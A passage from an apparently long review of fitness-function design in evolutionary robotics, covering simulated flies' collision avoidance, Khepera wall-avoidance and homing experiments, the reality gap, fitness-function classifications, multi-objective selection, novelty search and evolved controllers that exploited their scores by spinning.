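If it added enough points to bring the constant walker up to zero, a motionless fly would have 50 points at ratio 3 and a careful one 135, so the careful fly would have 2.7 times as many offspring on average. At ratio 10 the scores would be 400 and 485, an advantage of only 21%. A motionless fly that began to walk through just one safe encounter would gain 2% at ratio 3 but only 0.25% at ratio 10. In a population of 100, chance would usually outweigh an advantage that small.

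If the program set negative scores to zero instead, the same fly would have 1 point and its motionless relatives would have none. Every spin of the wheel would select it if no other fly had a positive score. Selection would still not distinguish between different negative scores.

The results at ratios 5 and 10 may therefore depend partly on a programming detail. Repeating the experiment with tournament selection would remove this problem and show whether the useful range of penalties comes from the fitness function alone or from its combination with a particular implementation of roulette-wheel selection.

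### A warning that is usually false

Chalupka and colleagues proved that the fly due to arrive second will see back-to-front motion, but not every object moving this way will hit the fly. Many pass well ahead of it, which is why Tehrani-Saleh and Adami found that only 20 to 30% of such encounters would end in a collision.

Whether an object hits the fly depends on its motion relative to the fly when it first comes into view, 60 mm away. A hit means coming within 15 mm, so the direction of that motion can deviate from a line straight at the fly by at most 14.5 degrees, the angle whose sine is 15/60. Larger deviations to one side still produce back-to-front motion, but the object passes safely in front.

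The share of true warnings depends heavily on the assumed 15 mm. Chalupka and colleagues gave their simulated flies a body length of 2 mm. If a collision meant coming within 2 mm, and fly and object walked at the same speed, the share would be only about 4% under the same geometry.

Real flies, however, need not respond to every back-to-front movement. A nearby object's image crosses the eye faster than a distant one's, so a fly can reduce false alarms by ignoring slow images. With a suitable speed threshold, the flies simulated by Chalupka and colleagues avoided 95% of potential collisions, and only half of their stops were needless. When the flies relied instead on the expansion of an approaching image, three-quarters of their stops were needless at the same level of safety. Direction of motion combined with speed is therefore a more useful warning than the figure of 20 to 30% suggests.

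Tehrani-Saleh and Adami report that avoidance did not evolve when encounters were random. They therefore made the warning fully reliable, and defended this bias by arguing that an unreliable warning resembles a lower penalty.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami's argument implies that if a warning is right 20 to 30% of the time, a penalty ratio of 10 should act like a ratio of 2 to 3 with a perfect warning, which is where the rule evolved. Ratios from 1 to 5 should act like 0.2 to 1.5, where we would mostly expect indifference. So random encounters should prevent the rule from evolving at low penalties but not at 10. They do not report which penalties they used in the random trials. If they included 10, the rule's failure to evolve counts against their argument, though they acknowledge that the extra noise of an unreliable warning could also be responsible.

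Their argument leaves out another difference between random encounters and a lower penalty. An object can pass just behind a walking fly and still come within 15 mm. Its image moves from front to back, so a fly following the rule keeps walking. When the fly and the object walk at the same speed, the geometry makes these hits as common as those with back-to-front motion, at about 30% of encounters for each direction. A fly that followed the rule perfectly would therefore still have many collisions if encounters were random.

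At ratio 10, walking through a front-to-back encounter would earn 1 point and lose 3 on average. Even if the rule prevented every collision with objects passing in front, a fly that used it would average −0.65 points per encounter, and standing still would be better as long as motionless flies weren't penalised. When direction predicts danger perfectly and the ratio is 3, a supposedly equivalent setup, the rule earns 0.85. The bias therefore did more than remove noise, because it made the rule much more rewarding than it would have been with random encounters.

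Tehrani-Saleh and Adami note that real flies may not approach each other at random, and that recordings of their movements could settle how reliable the warning is. They also propose giving the simulated flies feedback after each encounter to help them cope with noise. Hintze and colleagues describe gates that can use such feedback. These gates remember their recent inputs and outputs, and make an output more likely after a good result and less likely after a bad one. Five years later, the dissertation still lists adding feedback as a plan.

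### From simulated flies to real ones

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami conclude that collision avoidance alone is unlikely to have produced the behaviour in real flies. Even with a perfect warning, the rule evolved only in a narrow range of penalties and not every time. They add that fruit flies spend much of their time not walking and do not usually live in dense groups, so they are seldom on a collision course. The dissertation more strongly calls collision avoidance "highly unlikely" as the cause.

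The experiment shows that collision avoidance can be enough under favourable conditions, but its support for "unlikely" is weaker. Nobody has measured the penalty ratio for real flies, so we cannot tell whether it falls inside the useful range, and that range may depend on the selection rule and the controller. The simulated flies also saw one object at a time against an empty background, so they never had to pick out a moving animal while the whole scene drifted past, which is the problem Zabala and colleagues thought the real flies were solving. The experiment therefore could not compare the two explanations.

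Later work on real flies gives collision avoidance more support. An abstract on the seminar site World Wide describes experiments in which walking flies slowed down for small objects ahead and to the side that were moving from back to front. A simple simulation suggested that this slowing helps flies avoid each other. The researchers also found that LPLC1 visual neurons were necessary and sufficient for the response. This is evidence about what the behaviour does now, which may differ from why it first evolved.

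Tehrani-Saleh and Adami suggest that flies may have evolved the ability to tell directions of motion apart for another purpose, such as detecting predators, and only later used it to avoid each other. If so, their ancestors did not have to evolve a motion detector while every collision reduced their fitness. Simulated populations that started with a working detector might evolve the rule under a wider range of penalties than those that started from random genomes.

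## Experiments on physical robots evolved to move without hitting walls

A real robot that drives into a corner may get stuck there, whereas a simulated fly that hits something loses points and walks on. In 1994, Floreano and Mondada reported evolving wall-avoiding controllers entirely on a physical robot. They used the fitness function described earlier, which multiplies speed, straightness and distance from obstacles. The evolved controllers avoided walls, as intended. They also settled on a moderate speed and favoured one end of the robot as the front, neither of which the researchers had planned.

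### One robot, eighty controllers

The robot, a Khepera, is a disc 55 mm across that weighs 70 g. Six of its eight proximity sensors are on one side and two on the other. Its wheels can turn equally fast in both directions. The looping corridor measured about 80 by 50 cm on the outside and was 8 to 12 cm wide, so some sensors were slightly active most of the time.

All 80 genomes in the population shared one robot. A workstation a few rooms away ran each controller for 80 steps of 300 milliseconds and recorded its score. It then drove the wheels at random speeds for five seconds, so that the next controller would not start wherever the last one had got stuck. Each controller therefore took 29 seconds, each generation about 39 minutes, and a run of 100 generations around 65 hours, during which nobody had to intervene.

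The controller was a small neural network. It connected the eight sensors directly to the two motors, and the motor outputs fed back into the network at the next step. Each genome was a list of 20 numbers.

The first robots mostly crept or rotated in place, but by about generation 50 the best ones drove smoothly around the corridor without touching the walls. After that, only their speed increased. Floreano and Mondada repeated the experiment many times with the same result. The best controllers also avoided unfamiliar objects under different lighting, and they worked on other Kheperas whose sensors responded slightly differently.

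Floreano and Mondada compared these robots with a hand-designed controller based on an idea by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. In this design, a sensor that detects an obstacle speeds up the wheel on its own side and slows the opposite one, which turns the robot away. This works well until the left and right sensors respond equally, as they can in a corner. Their signals then cancel out and the robot stops. The evolved robots never got trapped this way, because the feedback in their networks made each motor command depend on earlier commands as well as current sensor readings.

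### Why the robots did not drive at full speed

The best robots reached 48 mm per second in open stretches of the corridor, but their motors could drive them at 80. Running the experiment to generation 200 did not make them any faster, even though the score is proportional to speed.

Floreano and Mondada attribute this to the 300 milliseconds between sensor updates. In that time, the robot travels 24 mm at full speed, compared with 14 mm at 48 mm per second. Its sensors detect a wall from about 5 cm away, so a robot heading straight for one at full speed gets only about two readings before hitting it. The 55 mm robot also has just 25 mm of free space in the narrowest parts of the corridor.

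Crashing lowers a robot's score so much because the score builds up over its lifetime. Adding up a robot's speed at every step gives roughly the distance it drives, so driving faster helps only if the robot covers more ground before it gets stuck. At 80 mm per second, a robot needs about 14 of its 24 seconds to drive as far as the slower one does in its whole life. If it gets stuck sooner, it scores lower, other factors being equal.

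*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) reports that collisions became frequent when experimenters increased the robots' speed. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because the networks had evolved to steer at a lower speed and might have steered badly at a higher one even with faster sensors. A stronger test would be to shorten the update interval and evolve the robots again. If the explanation is right, they should evolve to move faster.

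Published accounts differ on how far below the maximum the robots stayed. The original figures give 60%, while later papers by the same researchers give values from about half to three-quarters.

### Why the robots evolved a front

*Evolution of neural control structures*, by Mondada and Floreano, describes three runs. In all of them, the robots came to drive with the six-sensor side in front, even though the fitness function gives the same score for driving in either direction and the robot's body is round.

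The penalty might seem to favour driving with the two-sensor side in front. It depends on the reading of the most active sensor and does not count collisions, so a wall that no sensor detects adds nothing to the penalty. A robot driving this way could approach some obstacles through the gaps in its sensor coverage and keep its measured penalty low.

Driving backwards reduces the penalty for being near walls less than it seems to. The program takes the highest reading from all eight sensors whichever way the robot is going, so the side walls of a narrow corridor still count. More importantly, the controller uses the same readings to steer, so a robot that cannot detect a corner cannot turn away from it. Floreano explains in *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics* that robots driving backwards sometimes got stuck against obstacles they could not sense. Their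 speed term then fell almost to zero, which made them unlikely to reproduce.

Because the score multiplies its terms, a robot gets zero while it is stuck. If the score averaged them instead, a robot stuck in a corner that its sensors barely register (i = 0.1) would get 0.63, not far below the 0.70 of the sensible robot in the earlier example. Robots that drove backwards might also have survived.

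Collisions therefore reduced a robot's score mainly by stopping it, not through the penalty. This suggests that obstacle avoidance could evolve without any penalty, but Floreano expects that robots would then drive straight ahead at full speed until they crashed. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey reported 15 runs without the proximity term, using a simulated Khepera. They reasoned that a robot in a cluttered arena has to avoid objects anyway to keep moving fast and straight. Their robots evolved to avoid obstacles, though with mixed success. Five of the 15 controllers followed walls, which the proximity term would have penalised.

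### A battery and a charger

In preliminary trials in the corridor, Mondada and Floreano had used a simpler score without the straightness factor. The robots evolved to drive in circles just small enough to fit in the widest part of the corridor. Circling kept their wheels turning fast and kept them off the walls, but the researchers added the straightness factor to prevent it. They tried several versions of the factor before settling on the one with the square root.

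For their 1996 homing experiment, Floreano and Mondada removed this factor again:

fitness = V × (1 − i)

As before, V is wheel speed and i is the highest sensor reading. This time they changed the robot's environment instead of the formula. They put the robot in a 40 by 45 cm arena, painted one corner of the floor black to represent a battery charger, and placed a small tower of lamps above it. They also gave the robot sensors for floor brightness, surrounding light and battery level.

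The battery was simulated and lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. Driving onto the black area refilled it instantly. A robot's life ended when the battery ran out, or after 150 steps at most. Using the real battery would have stretched the experiment from ten days to about six years.

Returning to the charger increased a robot's score indirectly, by extending its life. The score did not include the battery level, and the program awarded no points while the robot was on the charger. But the program divided each robot's total by 150 steps, however long the robot had lived, so one that spun perfectly in the middle of the arena and never recharged could score at most 50/150, or 0.33. A robot that recharged in time could keep earning points for almost three times as long.

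A robot could benefit from the charger without recognising it. The black charging area covered about 3% of the floor, so a robot that drove around and turned at the walls would sometimes cross it by accident and gain another 20 seconds. Any mutation that made these crossings more frequent would have raised the score. This would explain why the lifespans of the best robots increased gradually, reaching the limit after about 150 generations. Later robots also spent less time on the charger.

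By generation 240, the best robot roamed the arena until its battery was down to about 10%, enough for five more steps, then drove to the charger, turned around and left. Floreano and Mondada also started it from four places at equal distances from the charger. With a full battery it avoided the black charging area, and with a nearly empty one it drove straight there. When they switched off the lamps, it ended up circling as its battery ran down, apparently looking for the light.

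This robot drove at nearly full speed most of the time, although its controller updated only every 380 milliseconds. Slow updates therefore seem to have limited the earlier robots' speed because the corridor was so narrow. Which side the robots used as their front may also have depended on their surroundings. Floreano and Mondada note that the homing robot mostly drove backwards. In another of their experiments, robots with a gripper searched for balls with the two-sensor side in front, and turned around to grip when they detected something.

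No term in the formula rewarded finding the charger or returning on time, and Floreano and Mondada describe these as goals that the robot created for itself. But the researchers chose the battery life, the trial length and the sensors, which together made recharging valuable. Floreano later acknowledged this, describing the approach as simplifying the fitness function by making the environment richer. The same formula produced circling in the corridor and homing in the arena, so predicting its effects requires considering the environment.

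Floreano and Mondada reproduced the homing behaviour from different starting weights, but the method had limits. When they put small obstacles in the arena from the beginning, the robots did not learn to return to the charger regularly. They then added the obstacles after homing had evolved, but after almost 1,000 hours the best robots could reach the charger from only a very few starting positions. Moving the lamps was less disruptive, and the best scores recovered in about 20 generations.

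### The reality gap

Evolving controllers on hardware is slow and wears out the robot. Mondada and Floreano report that their first gripper broke after 10,000 to 20,000 operations, or about two days of use. Simulation avoids both problems. Jakobi and colleagues could run 1,000 evaluations, each covering 40 seconds of simulated driving, in about 40 minutes on a 1990s workstation, roughly 17 times faster than real time.

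A controller that works in simulation may fail on a real robot, a problem known as the reality gap. Jakobi and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned in 1992 that such failures were almost certain because real sensors and motors are hard to simulate. Selection can make the problem worse because it favours whatever scores well in the simulation, including behaviour that depends on the simulation's errors.

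Jakobi and colleagues investigated how random noise in a simulation affects this gap. They measured how a real Khepera's sensors and motors behaved and fitted equations to the results. They then evolved some controllers to avoid obstacles in a 50 cm square arena containing four cylinders, and others to drive towards a desk lamp. For each task they ran evolution five times without noise, five times with the amount of noise measured on the real robot, and five times with double that amount.

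The researchers then transferred the evolved controllers to a real Khepera robot. They scored each controller out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation, and again out of ten for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

| Task | Noise in the simulation | Quality in simulation | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
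| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking light | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best average on both measures in both tasks. Eight of the ten controllers evolved with it scored at least 7 for their match with the real robot, compared with four out of ten at each of the other noise levels. However, the samples are small, and the researchers gave the scores themselves and describe them as subjective.

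In the simulation without noise, one robot circled the arena indefinitely by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route and began to hit obstacles on the side its controller ignored.

Too much noise in the simulation caused a different failure. One light-seeking controller used two sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received slightly too little light to turn the wheels. In the simulation with double noise, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot moved forward. On the real robot the fluctuations were smaller, so it jittered from side to side and hardly advanced. This controller scored 7 for its behaviour in simulation but 2 for its match with reality.

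Without noise, strategies evolved that did extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others. With double noise, the same genome could receive very different scores in two otherwise identical tests, which made it harder to select the better controllers.

But realistic noise did not ensure that robots behaved as the researchers intended. Jakobi and colleagues had changed the straightness term so that left and right turns cancelled out over a lifetime, which should have encouraged robots to turn both ways. They classified only two of the 15 obstacle avoiders as two-way turners, and one of those two had evolved with realistic noise.

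They caution that the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than most robots, and that their approach becomes less practical as a robot's interactions with its surroundings become more complicated. One alternative is to begin evolution in simulation and finish it on the real robot. In an earlier project that they describe, Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi evolved Khepera controllers that transferred badly but worked after a few more generations on the real robot. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* suggests that this hybrid method may offer the best compromise between speed and accuracy.

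Whether a transfer from simulation to a real robot succeeds also depends on what the experimenter needs from it. The survey *Evolutionary robotics* by Meyer, Husbands and Harvey describes a Lego robot evolved in simulation to explore as much of an open area as possible. The real robot took very different paths from the simulated one but still explored effectively, so it had crossed the reality gap for this task.

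### Two ways of reaching the charger

Noise can also change which strategy evolves under the same fitness function. In *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, Seth repeated the homing experiment in simulation with high and low noise. In the high-noise version, the sizes of the arena and charging area also varied between trials. Robots evolved equally high scores in both versions, but reached them sooner with high noise.

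Seth then examined six robots from each version. In the normal arena, their paths looked much alike and all returned to the charger repeatedly. When Seth removed either the lamp or the charger, the low-noise robots carried on as before. They had evolved only to drive straight and turn at walls, which happened to take them over the charger often enough in an arena that never changed. The high-noise robots circled when the lamp was missing, and when the charger was missing they searched the corner where it had been. Floreano and Mondada's physical robot had reacted to similar tests in much the same way.

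Only the high-noise controllers worked when Seth transferred them to a real Khepera. Seth points out that the fitness function was simple enough for quite different behaviours to earn similar scores. A high score could therefore come from a robot that was looking for the charger or from one that was merely passing over it.

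## Surveys and comparisons of fitness functions in evolutionary robotics

Seth's fitness function did not specify how a robot should get back to its charger. A term rewarding robots for driving towards the lamp might have ruled out those that passed over the charger by accident, but Seth would then have chosen part of the solution in advance. Experimenters decide how much of the solution to specify whenever they write a fitness function, and the field's best-known classification is based on that decision.

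### Seven classes

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys work on real robots and sorts the fitness functions by how much a designer must already know about the solution to write them. It distinguishes behavioural terms, which measure how a robot acts (for example, whether it turns when a sensor fires), from aggregate terms, which measure what the robot has achieved, by whatever means.

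| Class | What earns a high score | Designer's knowledge of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reproducing the outputs in a set of worked examples | Very high |
| Behavioural | Acting in ways the designer expects to solve the task | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple ability at first, then harder ones as the experimenter changes the score | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | A mixture of expected actions and full or partial success | Moderate |
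| Environmental incremental | Success in surroundings that the experimenter makes steadily harder | Moderate |
| Competitive | Doing well against other evolving robots in the same arena | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Completing the task by any means | Very low |

Behavioural and tailored functions are by far the most common, and designers develop them by trial and error. The Khepera's corridor score is behavioural by these definitions, because speed, straightness and sensor readings all describe how the robot drives. The simulated flies' score is closer to a tailored function, because it counts collisions regardless of how the fly avoids them.

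Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that designers also build in knowledge when they choose the sensors, the arena and the starting conditions, but they classify only the fitness formula. Their classification of the homing robot therefore leaves out the simulated battery that made recharging worthwhile. Wilkerson and Tauritz (2010), in *Outlining A Practitioners Guide to Fitness Function Design*, object instead that the classes are so specific to robotics that most fitness functions from the rest of evolutionary computing would fall into just one.

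### Obstacle avoidance under three scores

Suppose a robot has to cross an arena with five obstacles in its way, and a collision knocks it aside without ending the trial. A designer could write the fitness function in at least three ways:

- Behavioural: of all the times a front sensor fires, the share in which the robot turns.
- Tailored: the share of the trial spent driving forwards, minus 0.2 for each collision.
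- Aggregate: 1 if the robot crosses without a collision, and 0 otherwise.

The table applies these scores to five imaginary robots, which drive forwards for 100%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 0% of the trial.

| Robot | Behavioural | Tailored | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight ahead and hits all five obstacles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turns away from three obstacles and hits two | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Turns away from all five | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
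| Backs away from each obstacle and turns once its front sensors are clear | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Spins on the spot beside an obstacle | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The spinning robot ties with the best one under the behavioural score, and a robot that avoids every obstacle by an unexpected method scores zero. Nelson and colleagues use a similar example and remark that robots scored this way are evolving only to turn when their front sensors fire, not to avoid objects as such.

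The aggregate score has neither problem, but it gives zero both to the robot that avoids three obstacles and to the one that avoids none. The tailored score ranks all five robots sensibly, although the ranking depends on the weights. If a collision subtracted 0.05 instead of 0.2, the robot that hits everything would score 0.75 and rank above the one that backs away safely.

Nelson and colleagues argue that, for complex tasks, detailed scores mostly refine a strategy that a person has already designed. They therefore count it as progress when a robot evolves a familiar behaviour under a less informative score, but not when it only evolves the behaviour faster. The most complex behaviours they found combined three or four simpler ones. They cite four papers for these behaviours, three of which used scores containing relatively little knowledge of the solution. This is encouraging for simple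 scores, but four papers is a small sample, and failed attempts are rarely published.

### The bootstrap problem

An outcome-only score works once some robots succeed, but a random first population may contain none that do. Suppose a random controller has a 1/4 chance of getting past each of five obstacles, independently of the others. Its chance of getting past all five is 1/1,024, so a population of 100 has a 91% chance of containing no successful controller. If every score is zero, evolution faces the bootstrap problem mentioned earlier. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes how such a population drifts into an uninteresting part of the search space.

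The incremental classes avoid this problem. With only one obstacle in the arena, about 25 of the 100 random robots would succeed, and the experimenter could add more obstacles as the population improved. Or the experimenter could keep the arena the same and start with a score for an easier skill. Nelson and colleagues object that a designer who changes the score in stages has to plan the steps towards the solution as well as describe the solution itself, and may be unable to plan them for a hard task. They suggest using a tailored score until robots can do the whole task badly, then switching to an aggregate score and making the robots compete with each other. The task then gets harder for each robot as its rivals improve, without any change to the formula.

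In *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*, Divband Soorati and Hamann (2015) evolved simulated robots under four classes of fitness function. Few researchers had compared the classes directly before. They used NEAT, an algorithm that evolves both the structure of a neural network and its connection strengths. The tasks included avoiding obstacles and returning periodically to a goal.

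Raw scores are not enough for such a comparison, because a robot that spins may get a perfect behavioural score. Divband Soorati and Hamann therefore cross-compared the best controllers using the different classes of function, and examined how fast evolution converged and how well the controllers could adapt. They concluded that building more knowledge into the function can make a task easier, and that researchers should take the class of function into account when they compare studies. A robot that evolves homing under a detailed score has had more help than one that does so under an aggregate score, even if the two behave alike.

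The knowledge built into a fitness function can also be wrong. Scoring a robot by its distance from a lamp assumes that closer is better, which may not hold among walls and corridors. *Investigating an A star Algorithm Based Fitness Function* (2018) compared a score based on a path-planning algorithm with simpler scores based on distance alone, for robots whose bodies and controllers evolved together. The path-based score produced fitter robots in most cases, but its performance varied so much that the results were inconclusive.

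### Foraging organisms that barely moved

Chaumont and Adami (2011), in *Evolution of Sustained Foraging in 3D Environments With Physics*, used several of these methods in one project. Their simulated organisms had bodies of hinged blocks, which evolved along with the controllers, and had to reach food 10 m away. The first fitness function multiplied together one factor for each time step:

fitness = Π (1 + Δd)

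Here Δd is the distance in metres that the organism moved towards the food during that step. The formula rewards any movement towards the food, but the best organisms hardly moved.

Chaumont and Adami explain that this fitness function rewarded locomotion too little in the early stages, and the arithmetic supports their explanation. Because each step is short, the product is close to e raised to the total distance gained in metres, so the score barely rises over the small distances where evolution has to start. An organism that gets 10 cm closer scores 1.11, compared with 1 for a motionless one, whereas an organism that covers the full 10 m scores about 20,000.

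They then multiplied the score by a separate term for locomotion, equal to 100 times the distance in metres between the organism's first and last positions. Before this change, an organism that moved 10 cm towards the food scored 9% more than one that moved 1 cm, and afterwards it scored 11 times as much.

The organisms began to move, but they evolved speed more easily than steering, so they moved fast but followed targets poorly. Chaumont and Adami therefore capped the distance that counted at 1 m. Organisms that steadily approached distant food without reaching it could still outscore those that reached nearby food, so the researchers added a bonus for arriving. Organisms that had reached one item then tended to keep going in the same direction, so the researchers halved the reward for approaching food after each item.

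The position of the food also affected how the organisms moved. When it always lay roughly ahead, they went forwards without using their sensors. With food in front and behind, they mostly wiggled forwards or backwards and rarely turned. Placing food in four directions worked best, but after 40 generations only 3% of 400 runs had produced an organism that took different paths to different food.

Chaumont and Adami inspected the evolved organisms by eye, filled new populations with copies of the best one, and repeated this several times while placing the food more and more randomly. A later score counted the items an organism reached, which would have left almost nothing to select in the first population. The best final foragers could reach several items more than 90% of the time.

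This resembles the sequence that Nelson and colleagues recommend, which moves from a tailored score to an aggregate one, but it does not include direct competition. The researchers also selected the founder of each stage themselves, and this selection is another way of building in a designer's judgement that is not part of the formula.

### Fitness space

Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, place fitness functions along three dimensions, which together they call fitness space.

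One dimension runs from functional to behavioural fitness functions. For a walking robot, a functional score might measure the rhythm of the leg controller, while a behavioural score might measure the distance the robot covers. A functional score matches the designer's intention more closely, but it does not reflect faults such as a worn wheel that makes a wheeled robot veer to one side. A controller evolved under a behavioural score can compensate for such faults, although a robot meant to walk may end up crawling.

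Another dimension runs from external to internal, depending on whether the robot itself can measure the quantities in the score. The last dimension runs from explicit to implicit in the robotics sense mentioned earlier, roughly from many components to few.

Here, "behavioural" means almost the opposite of what it means in the seven classes. Nelson and colleagues would class distance covered as an aggregate term and leg rhythm as a behavioural one.

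To show how the framework works, Floreano and Urzelai compare two imaginary scores for a walking robot:

f₁ = 2a + b × d

f₂ = c + d

The variable a measures how well the leg rhythm matches a chosen pattern, b is the distance covered, c is the activity of the motors, and d is high when the robot's belly stays off the floor. f₁ is more functional, external and explicit than f₂. It is expected to produce efficient walking, but perhaps only after more generations and with a larger population. f₂ is expected to be easier to use on different robots, but it could produce robots that dance in place.

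They also warn that adding components can make the bootstrap problem worse, whereas Nelson and colleagues treat detailed scores as a way around it. Both can be right. Credit for partial success helps a random population, as the locomotion term helped the foragers, but an extra condition that a robot must meet before it scores anything makes the first success rarer.

Whether a fitness function gives evolution anything to select can also depend on the controller. In Floreano and Urzelai's own experiment, a Khepera robot had to drive over a black patch to switch on a lamp and then stay on a grey patch beneath it. The score was the share of 500 time steps that the robot spent on the grey patch with the lamp on, and the earlier stages earned nothing. Robots evolved to do this when their genomes encoded rules for changing the neural network's connections during life. When the genomes instead encoded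 a single fixed strength for all the connections entering a unit, fitness stayed at zero.

### Keeping objectives apart

Experimenters can also use multi-objective selection, which treats the terms of a score as separate objectives instead of combining them into one number. One robot dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Selection favours robots that no other robot dominates, which together form the Pareto front.

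The table compares three imaginary robots under a weighted sum of speed and distance from walls.

| Robot | Speed | Distance from walls | Sum with 20% weight on speed | Sum with equal weights | Sum with 80% weight on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Cautious | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

The balanced robot never comes first, whatever the weights, because one of the other two always scores at least 0.55. Neither dominates it, however. Multiplying the objectives would favour it, since it would score 0.20 and the others 0.10 each, but would select against the other two. Multi-objective selection can keep all three.

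Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, tested this on a simulated version of the Khepera corridor experiment. They split the score into two objectives, one for driving fast and straight and one for keeping away from obstacles. They ran 20 replicates with the product of the two objectives, 20 with each of several weighted sums, and 20 with multi-objective selection.

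With a 20% weight on driving, the robots only kept away from obstacles. At 60% and 80%, they mainly drove fast. Only weights of 40% and 50% gave good compromises, so the useful range was narrow, as it was for the flies' collision penalty.

Robots selected on the product of the two objectives did well on both, but they turned in the same direction at every corner, whichever way the corridor went. They got trapped in parts of the maze and visited less than 20% of it. Multi-objective selection also produced robots that followed walls more slowly and explored far more of the maze.

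Multi-objective optimisation kept fast robots that ignored obstacles and cautious ones that went nowhere, so someone still had to choose among the results. Trianni and López-Ibáñez identified the advantage of wall-following robots by measuring exploration. This was not one of the objectives because they had restricted the scores to what a real robot could sense, and a robot would not have known its position in the maze.

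Multi-objective selection had no advantage for a designer who only wanted a high score on the original product. Trianni and López-Ibáñez add that cases like the balanced robot may matter little in practice, because the Pareto front in robotics often has a shape that weighted sums can cover. They also cite an earlier comparison on a task that combined guarding another robot with collecting objects. It found no significant difference in performance between multi-objective selection and repeated runs with different weights, though the repeated runs took more computing.

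Separate objectives can also help with the bootstrap problem. In another of their experiments, robots scored nothing unless several of them worked on an object together. With added objectives to guide the early generations, the robots reliably evolved satisfactory teamwork.

More recent work shows that balancing rewards in a single combined score is still hard. In *How to Evolve Aggregation in Robotic Multi-Agent Systems*, Pagliuca, Trivisano and Vitanza (2025) wanted five simulated four-legged robots to walk and stay together. They first rewarded walking. Halfway through, they cut that reward to a tenth and added up to 7 points per step for staying about 1.5 m from the others. A similar distance reward had worked for wheeled robots that only had to gather.

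Over ten replicates, the average score rose from 1,655 before the change to 4,445 at the end, but the walking robots gathered very little. Most groups finished in roughly the cross formation they had started in, and on average the robots spread out during a trial. Pagliuca and colleagues point to a conflict between moving fast and coordinating.

The distance reward may also have penalised errors too lightly. Its formula is 7e^(−d²/64), where d is the average difference, in metres, between a robot's distances from the others and the target. A robot that is off by 4 m on average therefore still gets 78% of the maximum.

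### Selecting for novelty

Keeping objectives separate does not help much if they all lead selection away from the goal. Suppose a maze has a dead end right beside its exit. A score for closeness to the exit favours robots that enter the dead end over robots in the correct corridor, which may first lead away from the exit. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such a score deceptive. Deception differs from a bootstrap problem, in which the score gives selection no direction to follow.

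Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the score during selection. The experimenter chooses a description of behaviour, such as where a robot finishes, and the program favours robots whose descriptions differ most from those of earlier robots. If 20 robots have finished in the dead end, another that finishes there gains almost no selection advantage. The first to finish in a different corridor is likely to have many offspring, even if it is further from the exit.

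In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search needed significantly fewer evaluations than selection for the objective to produce robots that reached the goal of a deceptive maze. It also produced simulated two-legged walkers that went significantly further.

Novelty search has a smaller advantage when the score is a good guide. *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (2013) reports an experiment, with ten runs per method, in which groups of robots evolved to gather together and the score was not deceptive. After 20 generations, novelty search had found significantly better robots than ordinary selection with all but one of the behaviour similarity measures (p < 0.05). Overall, though, the results were similar, because ordinary selection almost always reached good solutions too.

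*Beyond black-box optimization* distinguishes methods that require knowledge of how to solve the task from those that do not. Novelty search needs less of this knowledge than the foragers' locomotion term, but the experimenter must still decide which differences in behaviour count. If robots in a large arena count as different whenever they stop in different places, each crash at a new spot counts as novel, and the search may keep producing crashes for a long time. The experimenter also needs a separate test to recognise when a robot has solved the task. Lehman and Stanley themselves say novelty search is "not a panacea".

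Quality-diversity algorithms reintroduce the fitness score, but make each organism compete mainly with similar ones. The widely used MAP-Elites algorithm divides the possible designs or behaviours into a grid and keeps the best organism found for each cell. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (Le Goff, Smith and Hart, 2026) combined MAP-Elites with a compact mathematical description of body shapes. The combination had the highest joint score for quality and diversity in both test environments.

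The experimenter must set the limits of a fixed grid in advance. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) introduces an algorithm that creates local competition by adjusting fitness scores, so it needs no grid. It outperformed existing methods on standard benchmarks. Among similar organisms, however, quality-diversity algorithms still select the one with the higher original score. If that score rewards spinning on the spot, a grid of body shapes can fill up with differently shaped robots that all spin.

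## Case reports of digital organisms that exploited their fitness function

*Reactive Collision Avoidance using Evolutionary Neural Networks* (Eraqi, Emad Eldin and Moustafa, 2016) describes a simulated vehicle that avoided collisions by spinning on the spot. The vehicles drove at a fixed speed, and a small evolved neural network steered each one using distances measured in several directions by a front sensor. A vehicle's score was the number of time steps before its first collision.

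This score worked on an empty walled track, which vehicles learned to drive in fewer than 50 generations. The researchers then moved to an open rectangular arena with eight vehicles, only one of which was evolving. They expected it to steer around the others, but it evolved to rotate on the spot, which kept it out of their way. They fixed the score by having the simulator detect rotation and give any controller that rotated on the spot a fitness of zero.

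### Why a survival score favours spinning

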